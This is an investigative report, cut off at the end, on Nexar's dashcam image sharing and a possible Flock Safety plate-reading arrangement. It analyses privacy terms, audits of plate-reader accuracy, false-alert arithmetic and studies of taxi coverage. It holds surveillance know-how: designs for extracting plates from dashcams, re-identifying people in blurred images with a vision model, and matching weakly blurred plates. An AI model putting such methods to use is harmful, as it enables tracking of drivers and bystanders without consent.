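| Nexar's home page | After the breach | Sharing is on |

The policy, the home page and the chief technology officer's answer agree with one another, but the 2026 post conflicts with them. Nexar may have added a question to the app's setup since it wrote the policy, or the setup screen may show a switch that is already on, which a marketing writer could loosely call opt-in. The policy is the better guide because drivers accept its terms. Most of Nexar's American drivers are therefore probably sharing images unless they have turned the feature off.

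Many Nexar users may not know that the company puts drivers' images on a public map. Cox contacted four or five users and heard back from about three, none of whom had known. Three people are far too few to estimate how common this is, but the result isn't surprising, because the sharing setting is on by default and appears in the app under "Road Safety", a name that doesn't suggest a data business. Nexar concedes on its home page that some of its sharing may count as a "sale" under state privacy laws.

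People outside the car are never asked for consent. If a blurred image still identifies someone, that person can ask Nexar to remove it, but must show that it contains information about them. They would first have to find out that a dashcam had photographed them.

#### Insurers, rideshare companies and fleets

Nexar's privacy policy also allows it to share identifiable recordings with insurers and "mobility platforms" (its example is Uber). An insurer or platform can send Nexar a driver's details, including the vehicle identification number and policy ID. Nexar may then report a probable crash to that company and hand over the video. Nexar needs the driver's authorization, but a driver can give it without noticing, because entering insurance details in the app is enough to turn on automatic reports to the insurer.

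These links show that a technical connection between Nexar and a company like Uber is ordinary, but not that Uber receives all of a driver's video or had any part in Flock's plan.

Drivers in fleets have less say. A fleet's manager can see where each vehicle is and watch its video, live or afterward. Nexar treats the fleet as deciding what happens to the footage, and itself as a contractor following the fleet's instructions. If the cameras came through an insurer, the insurer can also access the recordings under the 2025 notice for such fleets. For a delivery company with Nexar cameras, Flock might therefore have needed the company's agreement rather than the driver's.

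#### Police

Nexar makes its firmest statements about police in its least formal documents. In the 2026 post, it tells drivers that police cannot get their data without a subpoena. On a help page, it promises not to share information voluntarily with law enforcement and never to let its network become a "digital panopticon". It also says the network's design will not allow government tools to use it to track or locate people.

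The privacy policy leaves more room for disclosure. It says Nexar may give officials access in response to a subpoena, warrant, court order or "similar requirement", or to comply with the law. It then says Nexar may do so if it believes in good faith that disclosure is "appropriate in connection with efforts to investigate" suspected illegal activity. Read strictly, the second passage only narrows the first, so Nexar would still need a legal demand, but a looser reading would let the company hand over video because it thought an investigation deserved help.

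These rules don't seem to have been written with Flock in mind, since they deal mostly with an officer asking for a particular driver's recordings. Flock would have been a business partner collecting images of everyone else's cars and passing the results to police. Nexar could argue that a contract with Flock, a private company, was not "sharing with law enforcement", but that would be hard to reconcile with the help page as a whole, because locating particular vehicles for the government is what police pay Flock to do. The same page also bars outside companies from using Nexar's system to violate the privacy of people its cameras have filmed.

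The help page is unreliable in other ways. Nexar writes there that it "does not collect information about other vehicles", a few paragraphs after explaining how it blurs their license plates. Nexar also denies making commercial use of any personal data, but its privacy policy describes training its software on unblurred video.

#### The rideshare terms

The broadest permission is in Nexar's contract for rideshare drivers who subscribe to a plan called Nexar Rideshare Protect (Nexar, 2024). The contract is dated 05/10/2024, which is May 10 in the American order. Subscribers bought a system with a road camera, an interior camera and the app, and could become eligible for discounts from their insurer. New York law governs the contract, and disputes go to courts in New York County, but the terms do not limit the plan to drivers in New York.

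Under this contract, the driver lets Nexar use any recordings and data the app collects and share them with third parties that have "a legitimate business use" for them, such as ride-dispatch and insurance companies. Nexar and the recipients may use the material "for any purpose" they see fit. The driver also acknowledges that they "do not expect any privacy" in what passes through the app.

Unlike the general policy, these terms do not require Nexar to blur the images first, and they apply to the kind of driver shown in Flock's sales slide. They would have been Nexar's best evidence if it had wanted to show that rideshare drivers had agreed to plate reading. Flock could say that it has a legitimate business use for images of plates, but a driver who signed up for an insurance discount is unlikely to have expected that use.

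The contract binds only the people who subscribed to that plan, and Nexar has not said how many did. Those drivers also accept the general terms of the Nexar app, and in its newer privacy policy Nexar promises to anonymize what it shares with mapmakers and other data clients. It is not clear which would apply if the contract and the policy conflicted. Passengers and nearby motorists have not agreed to either document.

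### What blurred images still reveal

Franchi and colleagues at Cornell Tech in New York tested how well blurring protects people when someone has a very large number of images. Nexar gave them research access, and they collected 25,232,608 dashcam images taken in the city between August 2023 and January 2024. They then acted as a hostile government agency might, testing whether they could find members of particular groups and learn where and when those people gathered. They did not try to identify individuals.

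They began with food trucks, whose owners often lack permits and face fines. They first asked Cambrian-13B, a freely available model that answers questions about pictures, whether each of about half a million randomly chosen images showed a food truck. It picked out 2,903. People checked a sample of these and found that about 70% did show one. Some of the mistakes were outdoor dining sheds with bright signs, and others were ordinary trucks with pictures of food on the side.

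The checked images were then used to train a smaller, much faster detector that could search the full collection. Labeling took four hours, training took 44 hours, and searching all 25 million images took 36 hours on a single graphics processor. The detector flagged 196,183 images. In testing at a stricter setting, about 90% of its detections were correct, but it missed half of the trucks.

Franchi and colleagues compared the more confident detections with the locations of food-truck violations recorded by the city. The median distance from a violation to the nearest detection was 127 feet. This is less impressive than it sounds, because food trucks gather on busy streets, where dashcams also take a lot of pictures. A fair test would have included the distance from ordinary points on the same streets. The speed is more convincing, since a few researchers produced a citywide map of food trucks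 in about a week, most of it computer time.

The researchers' second test looked for delivery workers on bicycles. The model did badly with the prompt "food delivery worker", so they searched for a bike rider with a box on their back instead. In a sample of 500 detections, about 70% were correct. They used the detections to map where delivery workers concentrate between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They also searched for nurses, protesters, police officers, dog owners and people in religious dress.

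The blurring did not stop this because it hides people's identities but leaves clues to what they are doing. Nexar covered each pedestrian's whole body with a blurred rectangle, where the usual practice is to blur only the face. But a blur keeps the average color of what it covers. In one image, a neon-green patch above a black one at the corner of an intersection was enough to show that the person was a New York police traffic officer. In another, the stalls around the blurred figures showed that they were at a farmers' market. A box on a cyclist's back can also stick out beyond the blurred area. And because the software blurs similar people in similar ways, a computer can sort the blurred shapes into groups without using faces.

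Franchi and colleagues also describe a 2014 Canadian case in which a woman sued Google over a Street View image of her outside her home. Google had blurred her face but not her license plate or address, and the court found that people could identify her from what remained. Nexar's blurring would have hidden the plate but not necessarily the house.

The study suggests that Flock could have made limited use of Nexar's images even with the plates blurred. A blurred plate leaves a car's color, shape and roof rack visible, and the researchers found food trucks by their appearance alone. Flock already lets police search for vehicles by description, and it might have offered some version of that search with Nexar's blurred images. The search would have been weak, since a gray sedan looks like thousands of others and Nexar's images of any one place are sparse, but an unusual vehicle, such as a van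 with a large logo, would stand out. The study did not test whether anyone could recognize a particular car, and it does not show that blurring fails to hide plate numbers.

This possibility is in some tension with Nexar's assurance that Flock had only "unidentifiable" data. The assurance is reasonable if it means that nobody could read a name, face or plate from a single image, but it is less convincing for millions of images with exact times and places. Franchi and colleagues cite an earlier study of phone records from 1.5 million people, which found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. Nexar reduces that risk by not saying which dashcam an image came from, which makes it hard to link a driver's images. But this gives less protection to a distinctive car that several drivers photograph.

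### The first app read license plates

Nexar's current promises are almost the opposite of its first business idea. Its iPhone app, released in early 2016, turned the phone into a dashcam and read the license plates of nearby cars. MIT Technology Review's *Bad Drivers Are About to Be Outed by a Dashcam App* (2016) describes a ride through San Francisco with Shir, then Nexar's chief executive. The plate numbers of surrounding cars appeared along the top of the phone's screen. If a car ran a red light, Shir could tap its plate number or report it aloud.

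Nexar aimed to give every vehicle a driving score. Digital Trends reported that the app recorded a car's plate and movements and sent them to the cloud, where software calculated the score. Nexar planned to warn its users when a badly rated driver was nearby. On a test drive with CBS News, an employee showed how plates that users had reported could come up as a hazard. This is much like a hot list, except that other motorists, rather than the police, add the plates.

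The app seems to have collected plates on a large scale. According to Engineers Garage's *An App That Aims to Rate Every Driver on the Globe*, it had recorded more than 7 million cars after 5 million miles of driving in New York, San Francisco and Tel Aviv. These included 20% of the vehicles registered in Manhattan and 45% of those in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shir told MIT Technology Review that Nexar had only "tens of thousands" of users at the time.

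Engineers Garage got those figures secondhand, and they probably came from Nexar, which was raising money and had reason to make its network look big. Each misread plate would also have added a nonexistent car to the count. A car counts toward the 45% if a phone recorded it once in several months, but a single sighting would rarely help anyone find it on a given day. Even so, the figures suggest that a modest number of drivers can quickly build a long list of plates.

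In an interview quoted by autoevolution's *Dashcam App Looks to Grade Every Driver Out There*, Shir said he saw few legal obstacles in the United States and thought there should be few. Nexar told MIT Technology Review that the practice was legal because the cameras photographed the plates on public roads. Flock makes the same argument for its fixed cameras. Shir added that the company was "definitely not interested" in where people were coming from or going. But the app sent Nexar each plate along with the car's location, so Nexar was collecting that information anyway.

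It is unclear when or why Nexar stopped rating other drivers. *Israeli smartphone app lets cars 'communicate' to prevent crashes* (Udasin, 2016) reported that in November 2016 Nexar launched a network in San Francisco and New York that passed warnings of road dangers between users' phones. By the summer of 2019, Nexar was blurring plates on LiveMap and describing this as a protection for the public. It may have stopped scoring drivers at any time between those dates, or continued privately for a while afterward, since it could still have read the plates before blurring them on the public map. Privacy complaints, European data-protection law and the better prospects of selling road data to mapmakers are plausible reasons for the change, but there is no direct evidence for any of them.

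Nexar had software that could recognize license plates from a moving car in 2016, nine years before Flock named Nexar on a slide in Georgia. The software ran on phones, and its accuracy depended on what phones could do at the time.

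## How a dashcam image could become a plate record

Neither Flock nor Nexar has published a design for the system mentioned in the Georgia presentation. However, Nexar's cameras already find license plates to blur them, and Flock already sells software that reads plates from other companies' cameras. These existing technologies limit which designs were practical.

### From picture to plate read

Plate-reading systems vary, but most go through roughly these steps:

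1. A detector, which is a program trained on pictures of plates, draws a box around each plate in the image.
2. The software cuts out the box and straightens it, because a plate photographed from one side looks slanted and squashed.
3. A second program reads the characters and, in many systems, the issuing state.
4. That program scores its confidence in the result, so that the system can discard doubtful reads.
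5. The software merges frames of the same car. If it reads a B in three frames and an 8 in one, it keeps the B.
6. The system adds the time and place. A fixed camera has one known location, but a dashcam needs a new GPS position for each image.
7. The camera uploads the record, unless a server did the reading.
8. The system compares the text with the hot list and sends an alert if it finds a match.

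According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, police license plate readers store a wider photo of the vehicle along with the plate. They also check the plate's text against databases such as alerts for missing children and the FBI's list of stolen vehicles.

Nexar's blurring software already does the first step inside the camera. To read plates there, Nexar would have had to add the straightening, character reading and merging steps. That would have taken substantial work, but Nexar had done something similar in its 2016 phone app, which displayed the plate numbers of nearby cars.

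### What a dashcam can see

Nexar advertises "clear license plate capture" in full HD for some of its cameras, according to 404 Media. The claim is plausible at short range. A full HD image is 1,920 pixels wide, so if the lens covers 120 degrees, each degree gets 16 pixels. An American plate is a foot wide, so from 15 feet away it spans about 61 pixels, or about 9 for each of seven characters. At 30 feet, each character gets about 4 pixels, and telling a B from an 8 is mostly guesswork. A 4K camera with the same lens has twice as many pixels across, which roughly doubles the range.

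Flock's own cameras can read plates from much farther away, largely because each one covers a small piece of road. In a product sheet, Flock Safety rates its standard model for cars going up to 75 miles an hour at 65 feet, and its long-range model for cars going up to 100 miles an hour at 150 feet.

Darkness is a bigger problem for a dashcam than distance. When a camera passes a parked car at 30 miles an hour, with the plate 15 feet ahead and 8 feet to the side, a daylight exposure of a thousandth of a second smears the plate by about one pixel. At night, the camera might need a thirtieth of a second, which smears it by about 37 pixels, or most of the plate's width. Purpose-built readers usually avoid this blur by flashing infrared light at the plate, which reflects it strongly.

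A car traveling just ahead at the same speed hardly moves in the picture, so its plate stays fairly sharp even at night. A dashcam would therefore read plates best in slow traffic and at red lights, and worst on parked cars after dark. That weakness matters because reading the plates of parked cars is a large part of the appeal of moving cameras. A dashcam would also read few plates on oncoming cars in Georgia and about 20 other states, which don't require front plates.

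### Three ways to read the plates

Software could read the plates inside the camera, in the cloud, or in stored video after someone requests it. The estimates below assume 300 readable plates per hour of driving and 150 million miles of driving a month, the figure on Nexar's website in August 2025. At 30 miles an hour, that is 5 million hours of driving a month.

| | In the camera | In the cloud | In stored video |
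|---|---|---|---|
| Data uploaded | 15 megabytes per hour of driving | 1.8 gigabytes per hour of driving | Nothing extra until a request, then about 130 megabytes per camera |
| Delay | Seconds, with a cellular connection | Minutes, or hours if the camera waits for Wi-Fi | Hours or days |
| Who holds the images | Flock has small pictures of cars; full images can stay with the driver | Nexar, Flock or both have unblurred street scenes | Drivers and Nexar have the video; Flock or the police get clips |
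| Nexar promise at risk | No identifying data from the road camera reaches the cloud | Blurring happens before upload | Only the driver can access stored footage |

#### Reading in the camera

With on-device processing, the camera would upload only the plate text, the time, the location and a small picture of the car. If each picture takes up 50 kilobytes, a camera making 300 reads an hour would upload 15 megabytes an hour, and the whole network would upload about 75 terabytes a month. That is cheap enough to send over a cellular connection, and a hot-list alert could reach police while the car was still nearby. Cameras without a cellular connection would have to wait for the driver's phone or Wi-Fi.

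Nexar would have had good reason to prefer this design. In a press release about car cameras, Nexar says the "prohibitive costs" of uploading and managing the data are one of the main obstacles to using it, and proposes processing it inside the car instead.

The camera itself could check plates against the hot list. *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022) quotes Langley as saying in 2020 that Flock was looking for about a quarter of a million wanted vehicles. At 10 bytes per plate, that list would take up 2.5 megabytes. A camera could store it, report the matches and delete every other read.

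Jay Stanley, who wrote that paper for the ACLU, says that plate readers would pose few civil-liberties risks if they only checked plates against legitimate, well-run hot lists. But Flock probably would not have wanted this version, because police could not have searched it for a car that nobody was looking for when the camera recorded it. It would also have put a police list inside hundreds of thousands of privately owned cameras, which would have been hard to defend after a hacker used the key in a Nexar camera to open other people's backups.

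#### Reading in the cloud

Nexar's cameras could instead upload unblurred images for a server to read the plates. If each image is half a megabyte and a camera sends one per second, it uploads 1.8 gigabytes an hour. The whole network would upload about 9,000 terabytes a month, 120 times as much as if the cameras read the plates themselves.

One image per second is also too few for parked cars. At 30 miles an hour, the dashcam moves 44 feet between images, so it will often miss a plate that is readable only from 15 feet away. Four images per second would catch more of them but would bring the total to 7.2 gigabytes an hour. To save money, Nexar has already cut the number of blurred images it uploads, so it seems unlikely to pay for this without a large contribution from Flock.

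A cloud server can run larger programs than a dashcam can, and it can reread old images when the software improves. Nexar also has experience with processing images in the cloud, since its plate detector used to run on the company's server. Adding a character reader before the blur would have been a fairly small change to that system, but a larger one in 2025, after Nexar had moved the blurring into the camera.

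#### Searching stored video

The third design needs the least new technology. Police would give a time and place, Nexar would work out which cameras had been there, and software would read the plates in their video. If 50 cars drove through the area and each supplied two minutes of video at 4 gigabytes an hour, the software would have less than 7 gigabytes to search.

A Nexar case study from Israel offers a small precedent. After a Nexar user filmed a dangerous truck driver, the manager of the truck company asked for the original video so he could check the plate and identify the driver. Nexar sent it to him, along with the plate number, the date and the exact location, details it said its app "gathers in real time". The case shows that Nexar could find a recording and hand over a readable plate. But it involved one video of one incident, requested by the truck's own company, which is very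 different from a search service for police.

Such searches would have been slow and patchy. Dashcams usually record over their oldest video. At 4 gigabytes an hour, a 64-gigabyte card holds 16 hours of video, or about two days of full-time driving. Backups in Nexar's cloud might last longer, but they probably cover only a small share of driving. Software that reads plates days later also can't alert an officer while a stolen car is passing.

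#### Nexar's promises

Uploading unblurred images would have broken Nexar's promise that no identifying data from the road camera reaches its cloud. It would also have defeated the purpose of the blurring, which, according to Nexar's privacy policy, is to prevent identification "including by us".

Reading plates in the camera would have done the same, though less visibly. Nexar could have kept blurring every image on its public map while the camera uploaded the same plate numbers as text, which would identify a car just as well as a picture of the plate.

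Nexar never blurred the backups, so searching them would not have affected the blurring of shared images. But the search would have contradicted the claim on Nexar's home page that only the driver can access stored footage. All three designs would also have conflicted with Nexar's assurance that nobody can misuse its technology to track individuals.

Reading plates in the camera seems the most likely design for the network in Flock's slides. It is the cheapest way to collect reads continuously and the only one of the three designs that could reliably send an alert within seconds. A search of stored video would have been quicker to launch, but it would not have made 350,000 dashcams part of Flock's plate-reading network in any ordinary sense.

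### Why blurred images were not enough

Flock's confirmed access was to CityStream, where Nexar blurs the plates. Sharpening the images would probably not have brought the numbers back. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a number called sigma sets how far the averaging reaches. The blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every *p* pixels by

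exp(−2π² × sigma² ÷ *p*²).

A blur with a sigma of 10 pixels leaves less than a billionth of the contrast between characters 9 pixels apart. An ordinary image stores only 256 levels of brightness, so differences that small disappear when the camera saves the picture, leaving a smudge with the plate's average color.

A weaker blur would be less safe. With a sigma of 3, about 11% of the contrast survives, so someone could blur thousands of possible plates in the same way and look for the closest match. Nexar has not said what setting it uses today, but its older server system used a "large-radius" blur, which is safer.

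Because of the blur, Flock could not have used CityStream to test whether Nexar's cameras could read plates accurately. It would have needed unblurred samples, and there is no evidence that Nexar supplied any. If Nexar didn't, Flock put the dashcams in its Georgia slides without testing them as plate readers, unless it bought some and tried them itself.

### Flock's software for other companies' cameras

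Flock can read plates with cameras it didn't make. Security World's *Software transforms existing IP cameras into cameras that can see* describes the launch of Wing, Flock's software for existing IP cameras (cameras that send video over a computer network). Wing let police search that video by plate, state, color, make and vehicle type, and by details such as a roof rack or a trailer hitch. It worked first with Axis cameras, and Flock planned to support more brands from January 2021.

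Flock Safety now offers three ways to connect other companies' cameras, according to its *Camera Integrations*. One links the camera directly to Flock's cloud and can "turn your video camera into an LPR [license-plate reader] camera." The other two connect through a video recorder or the customer's existing video software. Flock advertises them for watching live and recorded video and does not mention plate reading for either.

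The direct connection most resembles reading plates from Nexar's images in the cloud. If Nexar had sent Flock unblurred video, Flock could have read the plates with software it already had for ordinary footage. This makes the plan more plausible than if Flock could use only its own hardware.

But Flock's integration software seems to be built for cameras that stay in one place. A customer can aim a fixed camera at a lane, adjust its zoom and leave it connected all day. A dashcam has a wide view, bounces over potholes and loses its signal. Flock would also have needed to attach a new location to every plate read and to recognize when the same parked car appeared in several drivers' video.

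Flock also has some experience with moving cameras. Los Angeles police use its system to view plate reads from Axon cameras in patrol cars, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Flock can therefore accept reads from another company's moving cameras, much as it would have done if Nexar had extracted the plate numbers in the car. However, Axon designed its cameras to read plates, while Nexar designed its dashcams mainly to record crashes.

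### How accurate the reads might be

No one has published an accuracy test of plate reading on Nexar's cameras. The 2016 articles about Nexar's phone app report millions of recorded cars but no error rate. MIT Technology Review reported that Nexar would have both software and people review uploaded incidents to "weed out the junk".

The available figures come from police readers, most of them on poles. A dashcam would probably do worse because of the problems with distance, darkness and angle already described.

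Flock says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of license-plate characters in optimal conditions (Mark, 2026, *In one California town, Flock misread license plates*). The share of whole plates read correctly would be lower, because a single wrong character makes the plate wrong. If each of seven characters has a 96% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole plate right is 0.96⁷, or about 75%. The true figure should be higher, because mud or glare tends to affect several characters on one plate and leave other plates readable.

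Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that Flock has claimed accuracy of 93% to 99% at different times. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether each refers to characters or whole plates, and which reads Flock left out.

IPVM, a research group that covers the security-camera industry, found that Flock's system worked well overall compared with other products but got a license plate's state wrong about 10% of the time, according to Stanley. The test dates from 2022 or earlier, and Flock may have improved its system since.

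#### Roseville's alerts

In 2023 and 2024, Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The department counts 1,011 of them, or 71%, as misreads and 416 as correct. It says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

In its headline, Jalopnik wrongly concludes from this that the cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. The 71% is a share of alerts, and almost none of the plates a reader photographs trigger an alert. Wanted cars are so rare that misreading even a small share of ordinary cars' plates can cause more alerts than the wanted cars do. Roseville's cameras may well have read the great majority of plates correctly.

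The count still casts doubt on Flock's claim of fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Roseville's rate was about 708,000 per million. Flock's software may have improved since 2024, but a gap this large probably also means that police rarely report the misreads they catch to Flock. Jalopnik adds that the cameras missed some wanted vehicles, which a count of alerts doesn't include.

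#### The Los Angeles audit

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) covers August and September 2025. According to 404 Media's account, the department's nearly 2,000 cameras made more than 210.5 million reads in those two months. The cameras included Flock and Motorola cameras on poles and Axon cameras in patrol cars. The published totals do not separate the moving cameras from the fixed ones.

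Police received alerts on 5,911 different plates, or about 28 for every million reads, and took no action on 4,575 of them. The department recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests.

In another 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. 404 Media describes these as 161 innocent people whom police pulled over, but the audit passage it quotes says only that officers acknowledged the alerts and later investigations cleared the cars. Police surely stopped some of those drivers, but possibly fewer than 161.

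These errors usually came from an outdated hot list, which better cameras would not have fixed. Often another police department or the owner had been slow to report that a car was no longer missing. At one time, Flock made this worse by downloading the FBI's list only twice a day. Stanley points out that this could leave a cleared plate on the list for up to 12 hours.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that collects reports of plate-reader mistakes, attributes the detention of a car journalist and his wife in Plymouth, Minnesota, to a misread. But in what appears to be the same case, 404 Media reports that police in California had entered the plate of his test car as stolen, in which case the camera may have read the plate correctly.

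### How many false alerts to expect

A fairly accurate plate reader can still produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose a network makes a million reads a day in one state, where every plate has three letters followed by four digits, as standard Georgia plates do. That pattern allows 26³ × 10⁴, or about 176 million, combinations. Suppose also that the software gets the state right but misreads 5% of plates, and that each misread produces a random combination in the same pattern.

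For the hot list, take Langley's quarter of a million vehicles and assign 3% of them to this state, which is roughly Georgia's share of the US population. That makes 7,500 plates. The expected number of false alerts is then

reads × misread rate × listed plates ÷ possible plates
= 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 7,500 ÷ 175,760,000
≈ 2.1 a day.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

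| Change to the example | False alerts a day |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| The software misreads 1% of plates | 0.4 |
| The software misreads 25% of plates | 11 |
| The software gets the state wrong 10% of the time | 4.8 |
| Two look-alikes of each listed plate also cause alerts | 87 |
| The system ignores the state | About 1,400 |

The rule for what counts as a match matters most. A system that ignores the state will send an alert about a Georgia car whenever a wanted car in Ohio has the same number, even if it reads every character correctly. The figure of 1,400 is too high for real traffic because it assumes that all states use the same pattern, but the problem would remain at a fraction of that number. Accepting look-alike characters, such as an O for a Q, has a similar effect because it adds plate numbers to the hot list without adding any wanted cars.

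Langley says Flock compares the state as well as the plate and discards low-confidence reads, as the example suggests it should. But discarding doubtful reads also means missing some wanted cars. This would be a particular problem for dashcams, because so many of their images are only borderline legible.

The misread rate has a smaller effect, but it is the number most likely to change with dashcams. If a dashcam misread 25% of plates instead of 5%, false alerts would rise fivefold. Nobody has published the misread rate for Nexar's cameras.

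The example can also explain Roseville's 71%. In Los Angeles, the 337 recovered cars and 161 outdated entries amount to about 2.4 correct plate matches per million reads. The row with state errors has 4.8 false alerts, so two-thirds of all alerts would be misreads, even though the software read every character correctly on 95% of plates. That result is close to Roseville's partly by luck, because several of the inputs are guesses. The hot list may be much larger now than in 2020, and real misreads are not random.

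#### What human checking would change

Police can catch most misreads by looking at the picture. In Roseville, a dispatcher first compares the image with the listed plate, then asks the agency that listed it whether the car is still wanted. Officers who find the car must read the physical plate and confirm the number with dispatch before they stop anyone.

If such checks caught 95% of the 4.8 false alerts, about one would get through every four days. Outdated hot-list entries would then be the larger problem. At the Los Angeles rate, a million reads a day would produce about three alerts from outdated entries every four days. The picture can't show that an entry is outdated, so only the call to the other agency can catch these alerts, and only if that agency's records are up to date.

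Los Angeles requires officers to try to verify a license plate alert before stopping a car, but 404 Media reports that they often don't. Officers there often respond to a match with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and air support and order the driver out of the car.

Because a person needs to check each match, the dashcam would have to send a picture of the whole car, which the 50-kilobyte estimate allows. A dispatcher who received only text would have nothing to compare it with, and a tight crop of the plate wouldn't show whether the car was the right make and color. At night, even a picture of the whole car might be too blurry to confirm the match, and an officer would have to find the car and look.

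Nobody checks the reads that don't cause an alert. In the example, the software would add 50,000 wrong plate numbers to the database every day. Roseville correctly says its 71% misread rate applies to alerts and not to searches, but officers search reads from the same cameras and software. A misread can hide the car they are looking for or put someone else's car at the scene. According to the Institute for Justice, police in Richmond, Virginia, had a woman's car towed in July 2026 after an erroneous Flock hit placed it near a shooting.

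## How much traffic 350,000 moving cameras would see

The number of plates a dashcam can read depends mainly on how far and where its car drives. Nexar (2026) reports that its network has 350,000 cameras and covers 100 million miles a month. That is about 286 miles a month per camera, or 9.5 miles a day, which is very little for cars that Flock described as rideshare and delivery vehicles.

### Miles per camera

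A full-time Uber or Lyft driver in New York covers 286 miles in about three days. In a report for the city's taxi regulator, *Revised TLC HV-FHV Minimum Pay Standard Expense Model*, Parrott (2024) puts the average full-time driver at 32,500 miles a year, or about 2,700 a month. HR&A Advisors (2024) used documents from Uber and reached the same monthly figure from odometer readings in a random sample of 918 vehicle inspections. Odometers also count private trips, but a dashcam could record those too.

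At 2,700 miles a month each, about 37,000 full-time drivers would account for all of Nexar's mileage, leaving none for the other 313,000 cameras. New York may be a poor guide to other cities, because it limits the number of rideshare licenses and most of its trips come from full-time drivers. But even if drivers covered only a quarter of that distance, or 675 miles a month, 148,000 of them would account for Nexar's total. The mileage therefore supports the view that Flock's figure was really the size of Nexar's whole network. For comparison, Parrott counted 86,728 cars actively working for Uber and Lyft in New York at the start of 2024.

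Even for commuters, 286 miles a month is low. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends*. With a little under 300 million registered vehicles in the country, that averages more than 900 miles a month per vehicle. Many of Nexar's cameras must be idle, record only some of their owners' trips, or never report their mileage to the company. Such cameras would have contributed little to a plate-reading network.

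Nexar has published several other totals. Its *Building Smarter, Safer Roads* says that in 2020 more than 50,000 commuters and professional drivers recorded over 60 million miles a month. By July 2021, Nexar was reporting 130 million. Automotive World's *Dash cam data to feed digital twin of roadways*, from around 2022, gives 200 million miles and about 500,000 vehicles, and Nexar's *Our Network* gives 150 million miles for the United States alone.

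| When | Cameras or drivers | Miles a month | Miles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 50,000 | Over 60 million | About 1,200 |
| Around 2022 | About 500,000 | 200 million | 400 |
| August 2025 | 700,000 | 150 million | About 210 |
| May 2026 | 350,000 | 100 million | About 286 |

The average of 1,200 miles in 2020 fits a network with many working drivers. After that, Nexar's count of cameras grew much faster than its mileage, probably because it sold more cameras to ordinary motorists or began counting cameras no longer in use. The mileage seems to have fallen since about 2022, although Nexar's *An AI Platform for the Real-World* still advertises more than 200 million miles a month. The estimates below use 100 million miles a month because that is the newest figure and Nexar repeated it when announcing its merger.

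That is about one mile for every 2,800 that Americans drive, but the true share is lower because some of Nexar's driving is outside the United States.

### What "94% of US roads" means

Nexar says it covers 94% of US roads. In its May 2026 announcement, it applies the figure to its archive of 10 billion miles of driving, which suggests that a road counts if a Nexar car has driven it at least once in the past decade. If so, the percentage would not fall even if Nexar lost half its drivers.

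Nexar also claims to cover 98% of "US highway miles" in its 2026 post about the network, but 98% of "the main US highways" on its platform page. It concludes from the first claim that most incidents on major roads are probably within range of at least one Nexar camera "at any given time". There are too few cameras on the road for that to be true. Driving 100 million miles a month at 30 miles an hour takes 3.3 million hours, so about 4,600 cameras are on the road at an average moment. Even if all of them were on the interstates, which are about 49,000 miles long, they would be more than 10 miles apart on average.

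A more useful measure would be how many Nexar cars pass a typical street each day. The United States has about 4.2 million miles of public road, so if the cars' driving were spread evenly, each mile would get about 0.8 passes a day. But driving is far from evenly spread, which greatly affects what a fleet sees.

### How many streets a fleet of taxis sees

The best-known study of this question is *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* by O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018), published in PNAS the following year. They wanted to know how many taxis a city would have to equip with sensors to measure, for example, air pollution. They matched taxi trips from nine cities to street maps and counted the street segments that a random group of taxis would drive in a day.

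In Manhattan, 10 taxis covered about a third of the street segments, and 30 covered half. In Beijing, Changsha, Hangzhou and Shanghai, covering half took between 132 and 227 taxis, or about 5% of the fleet in the data, but covering 80% took about 65% of the fleet.

O'Keeffe and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected share of segments covered:

C = 1 − (1 ÷ N) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)^(B × V)

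N is the number of segments, V is the number of taxis, and B is the number of segments an average taxi drives in a day. Each segment i has a popularity pᵢ, its share of all taxi passes. The term (1 − pᵢ)^(B × V) is the chance that no taxi drives segment i that day, and the formula averages those chances over all N segments.

If a fleet makes 50,000 passes in a day, a street that gets one in every 10,000 passes has less than a 1% chance of going unseen that day, while a street that gets one in a million has a 95% chance. More taxis would mostly produce extra views of popular streets that the fleet already covers.

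In Beijing, the average taxi drove 245 street segments a day, so 211 taxis made about 52,000 passes over 27,000 segments, or nearly two per segment. They covered only half the segments because they often drove the same ones. If each pass had been equally likely to fall on any segment, they would have covered about 85%.

These results are less favorable to a plate-reading network than they look, because O'Keeffe and colleagues counted only streets that at least one taxi in their data had used. That excluded 9% of segments in Manhattan but about half of those in Beijing and Chicago, so half of Beijing's "scannable" streets is only about a quarter of the streets on the map. The Chinese data also came from a 20-kilometer box around each city center, where taxis are most common. But the records left out driving without a passenger, so taxis would actually cover somewhat more.

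Other studies of taxis show how much the time limit matters. *A survey of urban drive-by sensing* (2023) describes a study which estimated that it would take 1,700 taxis to cover at least half of Beijing's grid squares within an hour. That is eight times as many as O'Keeffe and colleagues needed to cover half of the streets in a day, though squares and streets aren't directly comparable. The survey also describes a study of Porto, Portugal, where 100 taxis covered much of the city at certain times but did not return often enough for some uses. *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets* (2024) reports that about 500 taxis could cover 90% of San Francisco's road segments, but also unevenly.

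A company that controls its cars can send them down streets they rarely visit. *RoboSense* (2026) tests this with simulated driverless taxis, using the same formula over one hour. Giving more weight to monitoring when choosing routes spread the taxis' observations more widely in space and time, but did not always increase the share of road segments they saw. Nexar would not have had this option, because its drivers go where they need to for their passengers, deliveries or own errands.

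O'Keeffe and colleagues thought that putting sensors on private cars might raise privacy concerns. They suggested city-owned buses and trucks instead, even for sensors that measure only air quality or potholes.

### Nexar's images of New York

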